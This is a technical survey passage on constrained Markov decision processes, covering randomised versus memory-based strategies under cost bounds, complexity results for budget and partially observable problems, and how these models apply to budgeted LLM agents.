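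*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) proves the rule for finite unichain models with bounds on average cost. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extends it to models with countably infinite states. For discounted costs, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) likewise shows that $M$ constraints require at most $M$ more actions than a pure memoryless strategy uses. Altman's book also covers the number of randomisations in the discounted case.

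With discounting, the best probabilities for choosing actions depend on where the agent is likely to start. In an example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the agent starts on the left with probability $\beta$ and otherwise on the right, and only its first step matters. Moving from left to right earns a reward but counts against a second requirement. If $\beta$ is more than one half, the agent should stay on the left with probability $(2\beta-1)/\beta$, which is 1/3 for $\beta=0.6$ and 1 for $\beta=1$, so no single memoryless strategy is best for every value of $\beta$.

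Subtracting a fixed penalty for cost from the reward cannot replace the bound, because no penalty makes a mixture of modes better than always choosing one. At the penalty from the previous section, 0.05 units of reward per unit of cost, always choosing deep is as good as any mixture. At any other penalty, the agent always chooses the same mode. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this argument against a narrow reading of reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis, on which a single reward function is enough for any problem. It compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well against an opponent who chooses among the three with equal probability, but a player who therefore always chooses rock is easy to exploit.

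### A coin, a counter or a single draw

The deep/light agent can reach an average reward of 0.7 by choosing at random each time, by using a counter to decide, or by choosing at random once and keeping to that choice.

| Strategy | Expected average cost | Expected average reward | Average cost of one run | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always light | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | Nothing |
| Deep with probability 1/4 at each task | 4 | 0.7 | 4 | Randomness |
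| Deep on every fourth task | 4 | 0.7 | 4 | Memory |
| One draw at the start, with a 1/4 chance of deep for ever | 4 | 0.7 | 10 or 2 | Both |

The counter gives the most predictable total cost. Over 100 tasks it produces exactly 25 deep answers and a cost of 400, while the coin often produces more or fewer deep answers. Counting also works in unichain models with several states. If the best strategy chooses randomly between two actions in one state, the agent can count its visits to that state and alternate between the actions in the right proportion. What happens between visits depends only on the action it takes there, so the long-run averages depend only on that proportion. Ross proved that for a single bound a round-robin strategy, which takes turns in a fixed order, is optimal. He conjectured the same for a "steering" strategy that depends on the whole history but needs hardly more storage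 than a pure memoryless one.

Checking only expected cost misses the risk of the single draw. The single draw gives the same expected frequencies as the coin, so no test based on the occupation measure distinguishes them. But for one agent that handles 100,000 tasks a year on a budget of 400,000, the single draw creates a 25% chance that the bill will be one million every year.

For a fleet, the same strategy may be acceptable. If 1,000 agents draw independently and handle equal numbers of tasks, the fleet's average cost per task has a standard deviation of only about 0.11 around the mean of 4. But if all the agents start from the same random seed, they all make the same choice, and the fleet faces the same 25% risk as a single agent. The operator could also assign deep mode to exactly 250 agents instead of having them draw.

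How long an agent keeps the result of a draw matters as much as how many agents make one. The agent from the previous section that retries a task until it succeeds chose deep mode with probability 1/5 at each attempt. It could instead draw once per task, using only light attempts with probability 5/9 and only deep ones with probability 4/9. The expected cost is again $\tfrac59\cdot8+\tfrac49\cdot12.5=10$, and the expected number of attempts is still about 2.8. Because the agent draws afresh for each new task, an unlucky draw affects the cost of only one task. *Splitting randomized stationary policies* (2012) gives an efficient algorithm for converting a randomised memoryless strategy into a mixture of pure memoryless ones with the same occupation measure. Each strategy in the algorithm's list differs from the next in exactly one state.

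### When the agent needs both

Memory can replace randomness only if the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, describe a choice that comes only once. One action reaches goal A with probability 0.6 and never reaches goal B. Another reaches B with probability 0.8 and never reaches A, and a third reaches each with probability 0.5. Suppose the agent must reach A with probability at least 0.55. Without randomness, it has to take the first action, so it never reaches B. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between the first and third actions, it reaches A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.25.

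In an example by Brázdil and colleagues, the agent needs memory as well as randomness. It can stay in the first of two states, earning one unit of reward $r_1$ per step, or move to the second, where it must remain forever and earns one unit of reward $r_2$ per step. The agent must achieve an expected average of at least 0.5 for each reward. A company faces the same problem if it can stay with its present supplier or switch permanently to another, and wants each to have half of its long-run business in expectation.

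A pure strategy either moves at some point or never does, so its averages are (0, 1) or (1, 0). A memoryless strategy moves with the same probability at every step in the first state. If that probability is above zero, the agent eventually moves with probability one, and the averages are again (0, 1). To achieve (0.5, 0.5), the agent can toss a fair coin once, remember the result, and use it to decide whether to move or stay forever. Pure and memoryless strategies still fail if both requirements are lowered to 0.4, because they get zero on one of them.

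This small model shows that the earlier work mentioned in the previous section was wrong to claim that randomised memoryless strategies can come arbitrarily close to every achievable combination of averages. It is consistent with the rule of one random choice per bound, because that rule assumes a unichain model. This model isn't unichain, since the agent can settle in either of two places and one of the two moves is irreversible.

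A strategy can meet this requirement only by making a random choice that permanently fixes the outcome of each run, which is what makes the single draw dangerous for the deep/light agent. No strategy could give each supplier half of the business in every run. An operator who specifies only the expectation will get a valid solution and may not notice that every run violates the intended requirement.

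### How much randomness is enough

An agent can in principle imitate any strategy with a single random draw at the start, by drawing the results of all its future coin tosses in advance. But imitating one toss per step this way requires choosing among uncountably many pure strategies, infinitely many of which need infinite memory. In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour (2025) asked when a draw among a small number of pure strategies is enough to match a given strategy's expected values.

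Their result applies to most problems with several objectives. If each of $d$ quantities has a finite expected value under every strategy, then choosing at random among at most $d+1$ pure strategies can match the expected values of any given strategy. Choosing at random among at most $d$ can do at least as well as that strategy on every quantity. The deep/light problem has two quantities, cost and reward, so two pure strategies suffice.

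The proof is again geometric. Main and Randour show that every achievable combination of expected values is a weighted average of combinations that pure strategies achieve. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of any number of points in $d$-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of them. If the achieved point can move in a direction that improves every quantity until it reaches the boundary, it lands on a face with fewer dimensions, so $d$ pure strategies are enough.

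The result applies to long-run averages, discounted sums and probabilities of events. It also applies to total cost if every strategy reaches the target with probability one. If an expected value can be infinite, a finite mixture may only approximate what another strategy achieves. In one of Main and Randour's examples, the agent collects one unit per step until it leaves for a target. An agent that tosses a fair coin after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps to decide whether to leave reaches the target with probability one, and its expected total is infinite. A pure strategy that leaves after a fixed number of steps collects a finite total. Any finite mixture of such strategies therefore has a finite expected total, though that total can be as large as one likes.

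The theorem limits how many pure strategies the agent has to mix, but those strategies may need memory and may give very different results from one another. For the deep/light agent, a random draw between always deep and always light satisfies the theorem, and so does using deep mode on every fourth task with no draw. Only the second guarantees that a single long-lived agent keeps its average cost within the bound.

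Sometimes randomness can replace memory. An agent that should do something about once every million steps can count to a million, or act at each step with probability one in a million. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (Dantam and Mayr, 2026) studies agents that must keep their average payoff above zero while also satisfying a parity condition, a general rule about which events must recur forever. In MDPs, randomised strategies without memory are optimal for this, while strategies without randomness can need exponentially many memory states. If the average only has to be at least zero, optimal strategies need infinite memory.

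Randomness sometimes cannot replace memory. Main and Randour construct a model in which some of the best trade-offs require the agent to go round a loop an exact number of times, and that number can be arbitrarily large. Any strategy that could produce two different runs cannot achieve these trade-offs.

Counting memory states can make a strategy look more complicated than it is. The usual theoretical model needs a separate state for every value of a counter, whereas an engineer would just use a counter (Randour, 2025, *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*). For most agents with a cost bound, this kind of memory takes few resources.

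### Why ruling out both makes the problem hard

Someone who wants the simplest possible agent may still insist on a pure memoryless strategy, but this turns an easy problem into an NP-hard one. Suppose the agent handles 100 equally common kinds of task and must always use the same mode for any given kind. Deep mode adds some reward and some cost, which depend on the kind, and the agent has to choose which kinds to answer in deep mode to get the most total reward without exceeding the cost bound. This is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem about packing the most valuable items within a weight limit.

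The problem becomes easy if the agent may randomize. It should rank the kinds of task by extra reward per unit of extra cost and use deep mode for the best ones, until always using it for the next kind would push expected cost over the bound. For that kind, it should use deep mode with the probability that brings expected cost exactly to the bound. With only one bound, the agent needs to randomize for only this one kind of task.

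Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved NP-hardness for discounted problems with a construction that makes clear what the agent loses. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a version of the argument. Take $N$ cities joined by one-way roads. Each city is a state, and each road out of it is an action that leads to the next city with certainty. The agent starts in its home city and earns 1 each time it leaves there, and each step counts half as much as the one before. A pure memoryless strategy always takes the same road out of a given city, so it either never returns home or returns every $m$ steps for some fixed $m$. If it returns, its total discounted reward is

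$$1+2^{-m}+2^{-2m}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-2^{-m}}.$$

An upper and a lower bound can together force this total to equal $1/(1-2^{-N})$, so the agent must return home every $N$ steps. A pure memoryless strategy always takes the same road out of a city, so if the agent passed through another city twice before reaching home, it would loop forever. It therefore visits each of the $N$ cities exactly once before returning home. Deciding whether such a tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete, so deciding whether a pure memoryless strategy can meet both bounds is NP-hard.

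An agent with memory can meet the bounds without making a tour. With six cities, it could go from home to city A, alternate between A and B, and return home from A on the sixth step. A randomised agent can meet the same bounds in expectation by mixing routes of different lengths, and linear programming finds the mixture in polynomial time. The problem is hard only because the agent is allowed neither memory nor randomness.

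Deciding whether a pure memoryless strategy can meet the bounds is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed strategy by solving a system of linear equations. As far as anyone knows, this makes it much easier than a PSPACE-hard problem. Solvers for such problems often work well in practice. In *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, Dolgov and Durfee (2005) reduce the search to mixed integer programming, which is linear programming where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each action gets an on/off switch, and at most one switch can be on in each state, which rules out random choices. The solving time grows exponentially in the worst case, but Dolgov and Durfee describe their method as computationally feasible, and it also handles costs with different discount factors.

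An approximate answer is often good enough. In the example with 100 kinds of task, the agent can solve the easy version, which allows randomness, and then use light mode for the one kind of task where the solution randomizes. The resulting strategy is pure and memoryless, stays within the bound, and gives up the extra reward on at most one task in a hundred. With only one or two kinds of task, the loss can be large, as in the deep/light example, but the agent can then easily try every pure memoryless strategy.

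### Objections to agents that draw lots

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives three reasons why it is hard to persuade people to accept randomisation in applications such as websites and self-driving cars: accountability, reproducibility and explainability. It suggests carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers as a remedy for poor reproducibility, but describes the other two problems as unsolved.

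Pseudorandom numbers can also make the agent easier to audit. If the agent computes each coin toss from a secret key and the task's identification number, an auditor with the key can later check every decision. Without such a record, the auditor has to estimate the share of deep answers from many tasks. A share of 26% instead of 25% would raise the average cost to 4.08, but the auditor would need about 7,500 tasks for that difference to reach two standard deviations. If the agent instead follows a fixed pattern and gives a deep answer on every fourth task, an auditor can check it almost at once.

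Explaining the decision to the person affected is harder. A customer who gets a light answer can learn that the budget covers deep answers for only a quarter of tasks, but there is no reason why this particular task didn't get one. A strategy that counts tasks has the same problem, because a task's place in the sequence is no better a reason than a coin toss. The difficulty comes from the bound, because the agent can use the whole budget only by treating some identical cases differently. Only a pure memoryless strategy avoids this, and it earns a lower reward.

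For a single agent with one cost bound, a counter is usually the better choice because it is repeatable, is easy to audit and keeps costs steady. A coin toss is better when people could exploit the pattern, for example by sending three trivial requests before the one they care about. It also helps when tasks follow a regular pattern that the model leaves out. If every fourth task is a routine status report, an agent with a counter could use all its deep answers on status reports. Copies of an agent working in parallel would have to share a counter to keep the pattern exact across all of them, but each copy can toss its own coin.

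## Which versions of the problem are PSPACE-hard?

If the agent sees its state and the model lists every state, linear programming solves the threshold problem for expected total or average cost in polynomial time, so the problem is not PSPACE-hard unless P equals PSPACE. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that computing optimal strategies for such models is P-complete, so using many processors in parallel probably cannot speed it up dramatically. They also proved a PSPACE-completeness result, but for agents that see only part of their state.

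The problem gets harder when the agent must remember more to act well, either what it has spent so far or, if it can't see its state, everything it has observed.

### Staying within a budget with a given probability

Haase and Kiefer study what they call the cost problem, which is to decide whether some strategy keeps the total cost within a budget $B$ with probability at least $\tau$, when all costs are non-negative whole numbers. In one of their examples, the managers of a research project can hire a programmer, travel to collaborators or buy equipment. Each action costs money and has an uncertain result, and the managers want to finish within budget with probability at least 0.85. The general form also allows requirements on the total cost that combine several inequalities, such as "at most 400, or between 500 and 600".

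A two-step model shows why the agent has to track its cost so far. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. In the second, the agent chooses between a safe action that costs 3 and a risky one that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. The agent succeeds if the total stays within a budget of 5. If the first step cost 1, the safe action brings the total to 4 and always succeeds. If it cost 3, the safe action brings the total to 6 and always fails, while the risky one succeeds half the time. The best strategy therefore succeeds with probability 3/4. An agent that ignores its cost so far succeeds only half the time, whichever action it chooses. Always choosing the safe action minimizes the expected total, at exactly 5, but half of the runs exceed the budget.

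The cost problem can be solved by adding the amount spent so far to the state. Each state $q$ becomes the states $(q,0),(q,1),\dots,(q,B)$, and one extra state stands for all runs that have gone over budget. In this larger model, the agent only has to maximise its chance of reaching the target without entering the extra state. Linear programming can solve this in time polynomial in the size of the larger model. A budget of a million multiplies the number of states by about a million, so the algorithm is only pseudo-polynomial. It puts the cost problem in EXP.

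Many of those states may be unreachable. For example, if every cost is a multiple of 1,000, a budget of a million allows only 1,001 different totals. The hard cases are those where the number of possible totals grows quickly. Ten optional purchases whose costs double from 1 to 512 can produce 1,024 different totals, and thirty purchases whose costs keep doubling can produce more than a billion.

Even checking a fixed strategy is hard if the answer has to be exact. Suppose the agent has no choices left, and each of thirty fair coin tosses adds either a known amount or nothing to the cost. The chance of staying within budget is the number of combinations of tosses that cost at most $B$, divided by $2^{30}$. Haase and Kiefer prove that comparing such a probability with $\tau$ is PP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a randomised polynomial-time algorithm accepts at least half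 the time. PP lies between NP and PSPACE. Their result is for acyclic models, in which a run never returns to a state before the task ends. Estimating the probability is much easier, since 10,000 simulated runs usually give it to within one percentage point.

### The proof for tasks without loops

When the agent also has choices to make, Haase and Kiefer prove that the cost problem for acyclic models is PSPACE-complete. The proof that it is in PSPACE uses recursion. Let $p(q,c)$ be the best possible chance of finishing within budget from state $q$ after spending $c$, and let $\Delta(q,a)(q',k)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state $q'$ at cost $k$. Then

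$$p(q,c)=\max_{a}\ \sum_{q',k}\Delta(q,a)(q',k)\;p(q',c+k).$$

An algorithm can evaluate this formula by following one possible continuation at a time to the end of the task and then reusing the memory. No run passes through more than $|S|$ states, so the algorithm stores at most $|S|$ unfinished calculations. Every probability it computes is a multiple of $1/D$, where $D$ is the product of the denominators in the model. These numbers therefore also fit in polynomial memory, although the running time can still be exponential.

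The hardness proof starts from a game in which two players go through a list of numbers, taking turns to decide whether to add the next number to a running total. The first player wins if the final total is exactly $T$, and the second wins otherwise. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete.

With the list 5, 2, 2, 0 and $T=7$, the first player can force a win by adding the 5. If the opponent then adds the first 2, the first player leaves out the second, and otherwise adds it. The last number is 0, so the total is 7 either way. If the third number is 3 instead of 2, the first player can't force a win. If the first player adds the 5, the opponent can decline the 2, which leaves a total of 5 or 8. Without the 5, the total can't exceed 5.

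Haase and Kiefer turn the game into an MDP by replacing the opponent with fair coin tosses and counting each number the agent adds as a cost. If the first player can force a win in the game, the agent can make the total cost exactly $T$ with certainty. If not, every strategy fails on some sequence of tosses, so the agent misses $T$ with positive probability. This would prove hardness for the requirement that the total be exactly $T$, but not for a budget, which only requires a total of at most $T$, because the agent could meet it by declining every number.

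Haase and Kiefer therefore give the agent a reason to incur costs. Whenever it incurs a cost $k$, the task ends at once with probability $k/M$, where $M$ is a very large number. If the task ends this way, the agent succeeds as long as its total cost so far is within the budget. If the task never ends early, a final step costs more than the whole budget and the agent fails. The probability of success is roughly the total cost before that final step divided by $M$, provided that this total stays within the budget, so the best plan is to make it equal the budget exactly.

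Each step of the MDP combines one decision by the agent with one coin toss, and adds a fixed extra cost so that the agent cannot use up the budget before its last decision. For the list 5, 2, 2, 0, the construction has two steps with an extra cost of 21 each, so the budget is $2\cdot21+7=49$, and $M$ is 28,224. An agent that copies the winning strategy always plans to spend exactly 49 and succeeds with probability about $48.98/28{,}224$. If the third number is 3 instead of 2, the best plan costs 49 or 47 with equal probability and succeeds with probability about $47.98/28{,}224$. The construction sets $\tau$ at $48.875/28{,}224$, between these two probabilities.

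For a list of $n$ numbers, the first player wins the game exactly when the agent can reach the threshold

$$\tau=\frac{1}{M}\left(B-\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{2^{n/2}}\right).$$

If the first player can't force a win, the agent misses the exact budget on at least one of the $2^{n/2}$ sequences of tosses, so its chance of success is at most $(B-2^{-n/2})/M$, which is below $\tau$. The model stays small because $M$ and $\tau$ have only polynomially many digits.

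The success probabilities in the example are below 0.2%, but the problem is just as hard when $\tau$ is one half. Haase and Kiefer show how to raise the threshold to one half by adding a first step that sometimes completes the task within budget immediately. However, the proof relies on very small differences in probability. For a list of forty numbers, the guaranteed gap between $\tau$ and the best strategy's success probability in a losing game is less than $10^{-18}$.

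### Tasks with loops

A model with loops can have exponentially long runs, so the recursion may need more than polynomial memory. Haase and Kiefer prove that the cost problem for such models is EXP-complete if the requirement can combine several inequalities, so this version certainly has no polynomial-time algorithm.

This proof also starts from a game. The first player names an amount, the second chooses among the moves with that amount, and the amount is added to a running total. The first player wins if the total hits $T$ exactly. In the MDP, chance again replaces the second player. Haase and Kiefer require the task to end with probability one under every strategy, so they let each move lead with some probability to a closing phase. There the agent can choose to add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to its total, so it can reach exactly $T$ unless it has already overshot. The agent can therefore reach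 a total of exactly $T$ with probability one if and only if the first player can win the game.

A requirement to spend exactly $T$ combines two inequalities, since the cost must be at most $T$ but not at most $T-1$. Few people want to spend an exact amount, but the same difficulty arises when an agent must gain enough utility within a budget. Haase and Kiefer show that it is EXP-complete to decide whether an agent can, with probability one, gain a utility of at least $U$ at a cost of at most $C$. In their construction, cost and utility always rise by the same amount, so setting $C=U=T$ forces the agent to spend exactly $T$. If both bounds apply only in expectation, linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time.

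For an ordinary budget, which is a single inequality, the exact complexity of the problem in models with loops is unknown. It is PSPACE-hard and in EXP. Haase and Kiefer left the gap open, *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2024) gave the same two bounds, and no later result appears to have closed it. Haase and Kiefer explain that their proof for acyclic models doesn't extend to EXP-hardness because exponentially long runs can have such small probabilities that the construction would need a threshold $\tau$ with exponentially many digits.

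More is known about the related question of which action to take. If each step costs 1, the chance of reaching a target within $H$ steps is the chance of finishing within a budget of $H$. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) prove in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that deciding whether a given action is an optimal first action for maximizing this chance is EXP-complete when $H$ is written in binary. Their models need not satisfy Haase and Kiefer's assumption that every strategy eventually finishes.

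Precision helps explain why choosing the best action can be harder than comparing the best probability with a threshold. A probability that halves at every step needs $H$ binary digits after $H$ steps. Comparing two actions may require all of these digits, whereas a threshold has only the digits written in the problem's input. Balaji and colleagues use this precision in their proof by storing whole numbers in the probabilities of reaching the target. They show that each further step can add such numbers and take the larger of two results, and that repeating this $H$ times can simulate any exponential-time computation.

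The same result applies to expected reward, and hence to expected cost, over a fixed number of steps $H$. Choosing an optimal first action is EXP-complete if $H$ is written in binary, and Balaji and colleagues leave the complexity of the threshold problem open. If $H$ is at most polynomial in the size of the model, both problems are in P. This difficulty does not affect the polynomial-time results for tasks that run until they reach a target or for agents that minimise a long-run average, because neither has a fixed $H$.

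A probabilistic budget is harder still to handle when some costs are negative. The total can then fall as well as rise, so tracking it only up to some maximum doesn't make the model finite. Piribauer and Baier show that an algorithm for the cost problem with negative costs would also solve the Positivity problem. This problem asks whether a sequence of numbers ever drops below zero, given its first few terms and a rule that computes each later term as a fixed weighted sum of the terms before it. When they wrote, it had been an open question for decades whether any algorithm can solve the Positivity problem for all such sequences. By contrast, minimising the expected total cost until the target still takes polynomial time when costs can be negative.

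### An agent that can't see its state

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent's observations may give only partial information about the state, so it has to choose its actions from what it has observed and done so far. According to *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether some strategy for a POMDP with non-negative costs has expected total cost 0 over the first $N$ steps, even if $N$ is no larger than the number of states.

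This result comes closest to proving that keeping expected cost below a bound is PSPACE-hard. The objective is an ordinary expected total cost, the bound is zero, and the task is too short for its length to cause the difficulty. The problem would be in P if the agent could see the state.

The hardness follows by reduction from quantified Boolean formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", whose variables two sides set in turn. One side tries to make every clause true, and the other tries to make at least one false. Deciding whether the first side can always succeed is PSPACE-complete.

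In the corresponding POMDP, one clause is first chosen at random and hidden from the agent. The agent then sets the first side's variables, while coin tosses that it can see set the others. The cost at the end is 1 if the hidden clause is false and 0 otherwise. The expected cost can be zero only if the cost is zero for every choice of hidden clause and every sequence of tosses. The agent must therefore make every clause true whatever the tosses, which is possible exactly when the first side can always succeed.

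An agent that could see the hidden clause would only have to make that one clause true. If the formula's two clauses are "$x$" and "not $x$", such an agent can always set $x$ to achieve zero cost, but an agent that can't see the clause has an expected cost of 1/2. For a formula with 20 variables and 50 clauses, the model needs only about 2,000 states, because each state records just the chosen clause, the next variable and whether the clause is already true. A linear program would easily solve a fully observed model of this size.

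A POMDP becomes a fully observed model if the state is replaced with the agent's belief, the probability it assigns to each state given its history. But the number of possible beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, there are about a trillion possible histories after 20 steps. The finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete. It is in PSPACE because an algorithm can go through the histories one at a time and reuse its memory, as in the acyclic cost problem.

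Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that an agent most likely cannot follow an optimal strategy using polynomial time and memory while it runs, even with unlimited computation beforehand.

With no observations, the problem is only NP-complete. A strategy is then a fixed list of actions, which a computer can check by calculating its expected cost. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, find the same complexity for models in which, at each step, the agent sees either the exact state or nothing. Seeing the state makes everything before it irrelevant, so the agent only needs to remember the last state it saw and how long ago it saw it. The problem is also in NP when neither the effects of actions nor the observations are random.

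The problem is again PSPACE-complete when the agent sometimes sees the exact state and otherwise gets partial clues. Bovy and colleagues prove this with a model that reveals the state half the time, so even that much visibility isn't enough to bring the problem back into P. The agent still has a small chance of never seeing the state during the whole task, and an expected cost of zero requires it to succeed even then.

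All these finite-horizon results for POMDPs assume that the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the model. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes that the complexity for a horizon written in binary seems to be unknown.

If the agent runs forever, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. This holds for the expected long-run average of a POMDP even when the agent receives no observations. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) considers an approximate version, in which the best achievable average is guaranteed to lie at least $\varepsilon$ above or below a given number and the algorithm only has to say which. This version is also undecidable.

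Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto prove that, for every $\varepsilon>0$, some finite-memory strategy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. A computer can therefore still search for a strategy with an average cost strictly below the bound by listing all finite-memory strategies and calculating the average cost of each. If such a strategy exists, the search will eventually find one. If none exists, the search may run forever, and no algorithm can always detect that none exists. An agent that receives no observations can come arbitrarily close to the optimum with a sequence of actions that eventually repeats.

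Discounting makes approximation possible because costs far in the future hardly matter, so an algorithm can ignore everything after a certain step. According to Latha and colleagues, an algorithm can compute the best expected discounted reward of a POMDP to any desired precision, but whether that reward is strictly greater than a given number is undecidable.

### Conditions, variance, windows and worst cases

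Several other requirements resemble an expected-cost bound but are harder to check, including a bound on the expected cost of only those runs that reach the target. Suppose a project has cost 1 or 9 so far, with equal probability, and finishing it costs 1 more. If the managers always finish, the average cost of a completed project is 6. If they abandon the projects that have already cost 9, it falls to 2. Haase and Kiefer mention this incentive to abandon expensive runs as a reason for assuming that every strategy reaches the target. To decide whether to continue, the managers need to know how much they have spent, which a strategy for minimising ordinary expected cost can ignore. Deciding whether the conditional expected cost can meet a threshold is PSPACE-complete for acyclic models. For models with loops and non-negative costs, Piribauer and Baier describe the problem as PSPACE-hard and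 solvable in exponential time.

Another option is to bound the variance of the average cost as well as its mean. For the deep/light agent, this variance is 12 with a single draw at the start and zero with a coin toss for each task. The variance is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{AC}^2]-(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{AC}])^2$, and a linear program can't express the bound directly because the mean is squared. *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013) proves that the problem is in PSPACE. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the problem is PSPACE-hard.

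Variance causes more trouble when it applies to total cost. Latha and colleagues list the problem of maximising expected total reward minus a penalty for its variance as EXP-hard, even for fully observed models. But not every way of avoiding risk is this expensive. They list entropic risk, which for costs is

$$\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta\,\mathrm{TC}}\big]\quad\text{with }\theta>0,$$

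as solvable in polynomial time for total rewards. This measure gives high totals extra weight, but past spending doesn't affect the agent's best choice. If it has spent $c$ and will spend $c'$ more, then $e^{\theta(c+c')}=e^{\theta c}\,e^{\theta c'}$, so the amount already spent multiplies the result of every possible choice by the same factor.

A window objective limits how long an agent can overspend. From every point in a run, the average cost must come down to the bound within a fixed number of steps. *Life Is Random, Time Is Not* (Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues, 2020) shows that deciding whether an agent can meet this requirement with a given probability is PSPACE-hard and in EXP, because the agent has to track its spending within the current window. If the requirement only has to hold from some point in the run onwards, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of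 the model and the length of the window.

A strategy may have to meet a worst-case guarantee as well as an expected-cost bound, as with the commuter who tries the train and goes home to cycle after three delays. One can find such a strategy by adding the time already spent to the state, removing every action that could lead to breaking the guarantee, and minimising expected time with the remaining actions. This method runs in pseudo-polynomial time. In *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, Randour and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard.

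### Upper bounds and hardness

A problem is complete for a class if the table lists that class as both its upper bound and its hardness result. All models have explicitly listed states and are fully observed unless otherwise noted in the table. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

| Problem | Assumptions | Upper bound | Hardness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted or average cost below a bound | None further | P | P-hard | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
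| Optimal first action for expected reward over $H$ steps | $H$ in binary | EXP | EXP-hard | Balaji and colleagues |
| Total cost within a budget with probability at least $\tau$ | Acyclic, costs not negative | PSPACE | PSPACE-hard | Haase and Kiefer |
| The same | Loops allowed, costs not negative | EXP | PSPACE-hard | Haase and Kiefer |
| Total cost meets a combination of inequalities with probability at least $\tau$ | Loops allowed, costs not negative | EXP | EXP-hard | Haase and Kiefer |
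| Total cost within a budget with probability above $\tau$ | Costs may be negative | No algorithm known | As hard as the Positivity problem | Piribauer and Baier |
| Expected total cost below a bound | Partial observation, short horizon | PSPACE | PSPACE-hard | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| The same | No observations, short horizon | NP | NP-hard | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| Expected average cost below a bound | Partial observation | None possible | Undecidable | Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto |
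| Expected cost of the runs that reach the target | Costs not negative | EXP | PSPACE-hard | Piribauer and Baier |
| Bounds on the mean and variance of average cost | None further | PSPACE | No PSPACE-hardness result | Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues |
| Expected total reward minus a variance penalty | Rewards not negative | NEXP | EXP-hard | Latha and colleagues |
| Average cost falls to the bound within every window, with a given probability | Fixed window length | EXP | PSPACE-hard | Brihaye and colleagues |
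| Expected total cost below one bound and worst case below another | Positive costs | EXP | NP-hard | Randour and colleagues |

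## Does that complexity apply to an AI agent with a resource budget?

An AI agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model reads its context, a text that contains its instructions, the user's request and a record of what the agent has done so far. It writes some reasoning, then either calls a tool, such as a search engine, or gives a final answer. If it calls a tool, the agent adds the output to the context and the loop starts again.

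We can model an AI agent with a resource budget as a Markov decision process whose state is the context together with the world around the agent. The actions are reasoning steps and tool calls, and their costs are the tokens, money or time they use. The language model is a randomised strategy, because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the context.

### Two formal definitions

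*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a user's request, a budget $B$ and a list of tools, each with a price per call. At each step the agent either answers or calls a tool with arguments it chooses. A call returns a random output, and the agent adds its reasoning, the call and the output to the context. The answer earns a score between 0 and 1, or zero if the calls cost more than $B$ in total.

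Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, limit tool calls and tokens separately. They keep the remaining budget $b_t$ as a pair of numbers alongside the context and update it after each action by $b_{t+1}=b_t-C(a_t)$. A successful tool call uses one unit of the tool-call budget, and every step uses one unit of the token budget for each token the model writes.

Both definitions set a hard limit for each task, not a bound on expected cost. If the score is pass or fail, Liu and colleagues' objective is the probability of solving the task within budget, which is the kind of problem described as hard in the previous section. The pseudo-polynomial solution given there also adds the remaining budget to the state. With a budget of 20 tool calls and 10,000 tokens, this multiplies the number of states by about 210,000. An operator who runs thousands of tasks and cares only about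 the total bill could replace the hard limit in either definition with a bound on expected cost.

The MDP model also fits an AI agent imperfectly in other ways. An MDP as defined here has finitely many states and actions, but a tool call can contain any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible texts of ten tokens. Liu and colleagues also let the tools and their prices change from one task to the next, so each task is a new MDP with unknown probabilities. They define a tool's output as depending only on the call, which suits a search engine better than a database that the agent edits, where the same query can later return something different. Li and colleagues assume that each action has a fixed result, which leaves out chance.

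The costs are also incomplete. Liu and colleagues leave out tokens on the grounds that they keep getting cheaper, while Li and colleagues count only the tokens the model writes. But an agent also has to read its context at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context and the model rereads all of it, the model reads 1,275,000 tokens over 50 steps. An MDP can account for this rereading if an action's cost may depend on the state, but a budget that counts only written tokens leaves out most of the tokens the agent uses.

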